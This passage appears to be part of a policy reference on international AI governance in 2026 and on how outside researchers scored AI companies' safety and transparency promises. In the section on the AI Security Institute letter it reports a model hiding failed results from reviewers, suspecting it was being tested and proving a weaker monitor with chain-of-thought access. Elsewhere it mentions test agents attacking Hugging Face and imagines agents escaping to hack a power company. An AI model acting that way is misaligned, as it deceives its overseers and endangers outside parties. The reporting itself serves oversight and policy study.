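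OpenAI's plan also lacks an enforcer. In its post of 30 November, the company asks for standards without saying who would write them or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Pachocki had been a little more specific in September, when he suggested that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could eventually enforce safety standards, as Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* reports. OpenAI can fairly reply that a regulator needs something to measure before it can enforce a limit. But the company had already named an inspectorate in 2023, when it had no measure to offer, and an obvious step would have been to combine that inspectorate with the measure it offered in 2026. Business Standard adds that the two companies have no common method for deciding when a model is safe enough to help train its successor, so an enforcer of Amodei's plan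 would need one too.

Those who want a ban, such as Representative Greg Casar, think that slowing down is not enough. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic would see a 90-day delay per model as only postponing the catastrophe. Amodei answers that a halt would let authoritarian states build superintelligence first and would give up great benefits, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

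Thezvi finds no argument in the essay for that belief, and no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included China and every other relevant party, and suspects the answer is no. If Thezvi is right, an agreement with China would remove one of Amodei's objections to a ban, but Amodei and Casar would still disagree about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely.

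## What governments have set up: the UN, the US–China channel and the G20

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked in 2026 for rules that would bind their competitors, and only governments can make such rules. Since August 2025 governments have created two UN bodies on AI and a channel between the US and China, and the US government has signed an accord with six American companies. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, has endorsed one set of principles, and Britain wants it to adopt a stricter set in 2027. Most of these arrangements help governments study or discuss AI, and none gives international inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

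### The UN's panel, its Dialogue and the Security Council

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, and no more than two may come from the same country. They review existing research on non-military AI and can't require companies to show them anything. They report every year, and the Assembly asked them to inform policy without prescribing it.

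The United States still voted against the members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, while 117 countries voted in favour. A large majority can evidently set up an AI body without US consent, as long as the body only studies the technology.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also says that governments need scientific evidence to regulate well, but may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. An annual report is a slow way to supply that evidence. Within five months of the first report, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and developed a version 6.2, and the next report will inform the UN's second conference in May 2027. The panel also plans shorter briefs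 on fast-moving issues, which might be more useful to governments.

The conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All UN members can take part, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly designed it to end with a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text, so countries took on no new obligations by attending. It gave governments without frontier developers in their countries a place to raise concerns with those that have them.

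The Security Council has far more power, since it can order sanctions or military action. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on 23 September and both pressed for global safety rules, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Altman argued that companies shouldn't make the most important decisions alone. Amodei had published his three-step plan eleven days earlier, and its last step depends on cooperation with authoritarian governments. Two of these, China and Russia, are permanent members of the Council. But a briefing creates no obligations, and the United States, which opposes a global AI regulator, could veto any resolution to create one.

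### The US–China channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. On September 25, the US government announced regular talks, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. China called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

The two countries had reached one earlier agreement of this kind, in November 2024, that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in the Korea Times, treats that agreement as a precedent. It suggests that existing talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners, which cover financial stability and misuse by malign actors, could expand to include loss of control and recursive self-improvement.

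If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Beijing might think the American government was behind it. Such an accident is plausible, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. A quick message through an incident channel, explaining that the break-in was an accident, could prevent retaliation, and Chinese engineers could use the technical details to stop the agents. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' logs, and the company would have to release them within hours. The channel would work much better if the two governments agreed in advance on what evidence they would hand over.

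Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may train. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The G20 summit in Florida in mid-December could give the two presidents another chance to talk. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who saw the summit mainly as such a chance. Washington had by then cut back the summit's agenda.

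### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which trains its own large models, did not sign. The accord covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

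The auditor is the most promising part. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that the company didn't write, and the law punishes false accounts. Few such rules exist for AI yet. If a company can write its own internal controls and choose who audits them, it can get a good report by setting itself easy targets.

The accord might still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception, so a company that falsely claimed to comply with the accord would risk similar action. A foreign government would have less reason to trust the accord, because it is a promise by American companies to the American government, and Beijing has no way to check whether they keep it.

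### The G20's first set of principles

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its members normally decide by consensus under a presidency that changes every year. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He sees this as real cooperation. But the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips during the same period, so the finding may only show that diplomats avoid such words in texts every member must accept.

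The consensus broke down in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit in Johannesburg. The other leaders adopted a declaration over American objections, although Argentina had also left the talks. Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*, reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used the summit to propose a global compact on AI. It would have required effective human oversight and banned the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. The United States then took over the group's presidency and changed its priorities.

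G20 ministers met in North Carolina at the start of September 2026 and agreed on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) presents them as a call to invest in research, commercialise it and help people adopt the technology. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* adds that the principles ask governments to regulate sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the cost of delaying a product. The principles aren't binding, but every member endorsed them, including China and Russia, and the leaders are due to adopt them formally in Florida.

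There was some disagreement despite the unanimity. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, supported innovation but warned of recent attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination. At the same meeting, Altman and Demis Hassabis said international standards and oversight were needed.

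A government that wanted rules for frontier models could also argue that the Carolina Principles allow them. Under the principles, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, governments should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and use new regulation for what those rules can't address. A general-purpose model that its developer can't control fits the second case well, because banking and medical regulators oversee particular uses of AI and not the model itself.

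### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, wants such rules. In a September speech he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to apply. He also announced an AI alliance with the United States in the speech, which may make it harder for China to see Britain as neutral.

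The G20's response to the financial crisis is a useful precedent for governing AI. In 2009 its leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which can't compel countries to act but publishes reviews of whether its members have adopted the agreed rules. A similar board for AI could review how well each government supervises its developers, without needing a treaty. But by 2009 banks had already collapsed, and the leading governments had experienced financial regulators who could carry out what they agreed. Supervision of AI is much less developed. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

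On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for what he calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes them roughly as follows:

1. *Control.* AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. *Transparency.* Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
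3. *Independent verification.* Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. *AI for good.* The technology serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles resemble what Amodei has proposed, and Burnham told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies. The compact lacks the waiting period in Amodei's plan and the kind of capability threshold OpenAI wants. These omissions are odd because Burnham's main worry is that AI is advancing too fast. The first principle could make up for them if governments read it strictly, as a ban on training anything people can't control, but they could also read it as a general hope.

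Burnham wants leaders to agree on the compact at a summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027. A developer that finished a new model every 120 days would finish about three more before then. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit and wants work to begin now. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the Florida meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

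### The letter from the AI Security Institute

Burnham based his warning partly on a letter dated 29 November from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which AISI published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). He read parts of it to the committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They see evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but they consider it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this without any human involvement.

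Some coverage made AISI sound more certain than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attributes the view that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript those are Burnham's own words.

The most detailed account of the letter, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), comes from a small technology news site, so its figures should be treated with some caution. It reports that part of the evidence for acceleration comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Nobody had independently audited either figure.

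AISI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra seem more informative. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being examined. When the model reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. If Faisal's summary is right, the extra information made the model a worse reviewer, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses. That would be a serious problem for developers who plan to have AI supervise other AI.

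Faisal also quotes the directors as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as intended. That means no developer today could meet Burnham's first principle if it were read literally, so its effect would depend on how much failure the compact tolerated.

As another reason for urgency, Burnham told the committee that more organisations had reported AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK notes that he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, especially after an attack that month on the Department for Work and Pensions that the government believes AI tools had enabled.

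### What the United States and China want

Burnham needs both governments for an effective compact. Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead the effort but has to persuade them to join (*How the UK should push for safer AI*). Trump is the more openly hostile. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. But his government does intervene at home. InfoCom, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the government examines the most powerful models before release and temporarily shut down two of Anthropic's in June for security reasons. Trump seems to object mainly to international rules, so he would be most likely to accept an agreement that let each country apply the principles itself, as after the 2008 financial crisis.

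China has been friendlier to international governance, at least when it has a large part in designing it. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China is more suspicious of safety rules from American companies. Eastland reports that during the week of the September ministerial, an account linked to the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its best models. The compact's fourth principle could add to that suspicion. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", and Beijing may wonder whether that would include China.

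Britain may not press for a decision soon. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a report by the news site Politico, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham is expected to avoid any major step in Florida and begin private talks instead. Faisal gives the summit's dates as 14–15 December. If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles there, Burnham will begin his presidency just after they advise governments not to create new AI regulators.

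King Charles has tried to persuade the companies directly. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", though much would depend on what "proportionate" means. The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

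### Who verifies and who enforces

The table compares these arrangements with the five functions of international governance listed at the start of this reference. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal.

| Arrangement | Shared assessment | Common standards | Verification | Enforcement | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes, every year | No | Nobody | Nobody | No |
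| Global Dialogue | Discusses the panel's findings | Discussion only | Nobody | Nobody | Discussion only |
| UN Security Council | No | None for frontier AI | Nobody | Could order sanctions, but has no AI agreement to enforce | No |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Information about incidents | None announced | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| White House Accord | No | Broad duties for six companies | External auditors | No legal penalty | No |
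| Carolina Principles | No | Advice to governments | Nobody | Nobody | General aims |
| Manchester Compact | AISI offers its expertise | AISI is preparing some | Independent experts, not yet named | Nobody named | A general aim |

Only the accord and the proposed compact provide for verification, and under both the experts would check companies. Nobody would check whether a government was keeping a promise about its own AI projects, which is what the US and China would most want to know about each other.

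### Two powers or everyone

The strongest argument for starting with the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times gives the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves 5% for the other 164 UN members, including Britain, India and Japan. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that five American companies hold about 70%. These are rough estimates that may not count the same thing, since an American company's data centre in Ireland could be counted under either country. But an agreement without the United States and China could restrain frontier training only if their combined share were far below the estimated 90%.

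A small group can also agree more easily. If each government had an independent 95% chance of accepting a text, two governments would both accept it about 90% of the time, 20 would all accept it about 36% of the time, and all 193 UN members would accept it about 0.005% of the time (0.95^193). Real governments influence each other, though, and negotiators can weaken a text until nobody objects. The 20 or so members who unanimously agreed to the Carolina Principles were agreeing to non-binding advice, and limits on training would be much harder to agree on.

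Countries without frontier developers have good reasons to distrust an agreement between two powers, one being that it could limit their access to the technology. Modi complained in Johannesburg that technology was becoming concentrated in a few hands, and he called for open-source models instead of exclusive ones. Open models help a country that can't afford to train its own, but a developer can't take published weights back from a criminal. A rule that keeps powerful models with "good actors" might therefore protect a poor country from attacks but also make it permanently dependent on foreign suppliers.

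The other reason is that they would share the danger without having a say in it. If a company in California or Hangzhou lost control of a system, the damage could reach countries whose governments never agreed to the risk. Many of these countries also have little say in AI governance outside the UN. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives there.

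Middle powers have begun to organise. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a September statement by 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland. It appears to be the joint call that asked UN members to explore a new institution. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it. Britain did not sign, perhaps to preserve its role as a broker, though it had said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Countries outside the United States and China together have only about a tenth of the computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' figures.

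They have more influence over the supply of chips. Any agreement that relies on controlling new chips needs the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. The National reports Dutch opposition to an American measure that would further limit China's access to chips. If two powers wanted to impose chip controls on everyone else, they would first have to offer these suppliers something.

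Even a treaty that every country joined would be hard to enforce against the United States or China. The General Assembly can create a body over American objections, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and either government could veto sanctions against itself. The treaty would help more against other countries, especially if training costs keep falling.

It therefore makes sense for the United States and China to agree on limits and inspections first, and for others to join on terms that include access to the technology and a say in changing the rules. Chemical weapons provide a partial precedent. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to destroy most of their stocks. It never took effect, but it helped the negotiations for the worldwide convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and did take effect. The precedent is only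 partial because both governments had by then decided that they could manage without chemical weapons, whereas neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks it can manage without advanced AI.

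## The promises to inform the public, and the studies that scored them

International bodies mostly let developers decide what the public learns about AI. Developers have made promises about this since 2016, some on their own initiative and some at a government's request. Outside researchers have scored how well developers kept several of these promises.

### What the companies promised

The oldest of these promises, and one of the loosest, dates from September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. One of the nonprofit's aims was to advance the public's understanding of AI. Because this aim belonged to a shared organisation, it did not commit any single founder to do anything specific.

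In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. It expected to publish less in the future for reasons of safety and security, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Because OpenAI announced this in advance, publishing less would hardly break its promise. OpenAI made a stronger commitment to cooperate. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though OpenAI would judge both the chance and the other project's values.

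Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reprint the wording in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In the sixth commitment, companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". These reports should include safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities that can be responsibly disclosed. The eighth commitment includes "helping citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology". Five days after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, to help the public understand the same four things.

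The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company slightly behind the frontier could have kept releasing models without having to report on any of them. The September version was considerably better because it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks for dealing with severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but the companies decide when to apply an exception for openness that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

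At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers made a narrower promise, to share aggregated findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The public could learn a good deal about AI at work from such findings, but probably not much about its dangers.

In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published on 26 April, Altman (2026) promised that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Anyone can check this by comparing old and new texts. The 2026 principles leave out the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival, and they don't mention the Charter, so readers can't tell whether that promise still holds. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before it continues. OpenAI could say that its promise covers only later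 changes, but it could easily have explained this one too.

The table applies the five questions from the beginning of this reference.

| Promise | Specific? | Dated? | Can outsiders check? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016: advance public understanding | No | No | Only whether it does something | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018: share research; help a rival close to AGI | Partly | A rough trigger for the help, none for publication | Publications, yes; the trigger, hardly | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
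| Frontier Model Forum, 2023: help the public understand AI | Names four subjects, but no amount | No | Only whether it does something | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| White House, 2023: report abilities, limits and uses | Fairly | When a company releases a covered model | Yes, but not whether a report is accurate | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| White House, 2023: help citizens understand AI | Names four subjects, but no amount | No | Partly | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
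| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, by February 2025 | Yes, but not whether a company follows it | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's principles, 2026: explain changes | Fairly | When the principles change | Yes, by comparing texts | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

The Seoul promise does best, mostly because it has a deadline. Some later statements would do worse than anything in the table. For example, Altman and Pachocki said in June 2026 that OpenAI's "first commitment" was to build AI in service of humanity, but OpenAI could describe almost any product that way.

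### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments

None of the promises named anyone to check whether it was kept, so researchers volunteered to do it. Wang and colleagues examined all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the original text, and gave a company one point or none for each. To earn the point for safety evaluations, a company had to publish tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and not just tests for toxic or biased language.

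The researchers accepted only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and journalism. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship. They searched for documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The whole team then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a score.

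The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), which the paper calls substantial. But companies ended up with about 53% of the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The paper gives the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core reason for the disagreements.

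OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%.

OpenAI's result can be recomputed from the individual scores. "Red-teaming" below means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

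| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 of 4 | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
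| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering a trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **25 of 30 (83.3%)** | |

Three of the five points that OpenAI missed concern informing the public. Overall, the companies seem to have told the public about their models' abilities much more readily than about the dangers. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations that met the standard for severe risks, and five published the results of adversarial testing.

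Companies scored highest on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies whose models made no audio or images automatically received all four points. The eight companies whose models did make audio or images averaged 83.9%, still the highest result for any commitment.

The companies scored lowest on security of model weights, with an average that the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company that received all three points by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models. The sixteen companies have 11 of a possible 48 points (22.9%) with Palantir's three included, and 8 (16.7%) without them.

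### Why no company passed on helping citizens

None of the sixteen earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although several had tried. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI received no point because the fund's description mentioned only AI's capabilities, not its nature, limitations or impact. Microsoft had also hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, which didn't count because it was a single event, not a lasting programme. Anthropic had helped consult about 1,000 Americans on rules for an AI system, but Wang and colleagues decided this collected opinions without teaching anyone.

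These decisions follow the study's criteria, under which an initiative had to be educational, last for some time and cover all four subjects. But the White House text doesn't require an initiative to last, or a single initiative to cover all four. A more generous scorer could have given OpenAI the point, for a total of 26 out of 30.

Wang and colleagues were more lenient about the equally vague promise to protect children. Meta earned that point through partnerships with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They explain that they credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Both approaches are defensible, but the choice between them can affect a score as much as the company's conduct does.

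Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not say whether these covered its AI systems. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, six replied. Anthropic went further and published a page listing its commitments and the steps it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, although such a page is still the company's own account.

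### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how responsibly nine companies develop AI, whether or not they promised anything. It uses 37 indicators in six domains and evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

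| Company | Score | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

On the index's scale an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and a C 2.0, with about 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus. Anthropic's six domain grades were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, so:

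*average = (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55*

Anthropic's published score is 2.66, which is much closer to a B− (2.7) than to the C+ it received, so the index appears to round letter grades down. If the domain grades were also rounded down, an average of those letters will usually be too low. Rounding down also means that small differences can change a grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, missing another C+ by only 0.02 points, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

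The three leaders did best at sharing information, the domain closest to the promises in this section. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), explains how its models should behave and reports serious incidents. Two others are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. Endorsement measures agreement more than openness, because a company could be open about its work and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The experts could give this indicator little weight, but readers can't see whether they did, because individual grades are confidential.

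The survey is the companies' main chance to reply. Its 35 questions cover subjects they often keep private, such as whistleblowing and the use of models inside the company. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented five companies' participation in the winter edition as a win for transparency. Five companies also answered in the summer: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation because the Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules and might otherwise have been at a disadvantage.

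The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier makes such conditions understandable, but they make a pledge much harder to check, because outsiders would need to know how the company judged its rivals.

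eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds the sensible warning that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model works. A company could publish excellent policies and still release a model that behaves badly.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The nonprofit gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade for the risk policy due by 10 February. Anthropic got the best grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

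The other six companies had apparently fulfilled every part, yet none got more than a B−. The grades must therefore measure the quality of the policies as well as whether a company did what it promised. The Midas Project criticised all the companies for vague and incomplete risk thresholds. It didn't explain in its announcement how it combined quality and compliance into one grade, so a C in the tracker is hard to interpret.

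A simple count avoids this problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from the list and were ten months late by that date: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's summer index was still telling Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework. These are the clearest breaches of any promise in this section, and so far they have mainly led to a few low grades.

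Even a count requires a rule about what to include. An earlier list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes xAI's framework as a draft, so a scorer could have said that xAI met or missed the deadline, depending on whether a draft counted.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks, and the median score was about 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. The report found many of their commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do, or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its word.

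None of this work settles whether companies follow their frameworks. When the companies announced the commitments in May 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks said or whether companies were following them. The trackers now cover what the frameworks say, but checking whether companies follow them is harder because it requires evidence from inside the companies. A company can also rewrite its framework before a difficult condition applies, and a tracker that checks only for a published framework would still give the company credit.

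### The limits of scoring from public evidence

Wang and colleagues gave a point only where they found sufficient public evidence, so some companies probably scored lower than their conduct deserved. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored nothing in that category because it hadn't shown that they covered the required risks. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, since describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Only the sixth White House commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

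Scores can also be too high. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company that exaggerates in its own documents would score better than one that says nothing, at least until someone discovers the exaggeration.

The scores also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally, so public reporting was worth seven points and rewards for reporting flaws were worth only two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, OpenAI would have 85%, Anthropic 77%, Microsoft 74% and Google 72%, so Microsoft would overtake Google. The automatic points also affect the scores. Anthropic received four of them for the commitment to mark generated audio and images, which it didn't produce. Without that commitment, it would score 20 of 26,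 or 76.9%, and its lead over Google would almost disappear. Half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic.

The same four companies stay at the top and Apple stays at the bottom under either set of weights, so the rough groups are more reliable than the exact order. Anthropic came second among the White House signatories and first in the index, and it got the best grade in the Midas tracker. This agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the assessments were independent, because all three relied heavily on what companies had published. Anthropic publishes a lot, so it would probably do well in any assessment of this kind.

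The choice of model can also matter. Wang and colleagues list Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, but their study ran to the end of 2024 and Google had released Gemini 1.5 that February. For Microsoft, they used Phi-4, a small model, although many of Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models.

None of these scores shows that a promise changed what a company did. Several signatories were already publishing reports on their models before July 2023, and the study has no earlier scores for comparison. The companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of a promise, researchers would need to score companies before and after they made it, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

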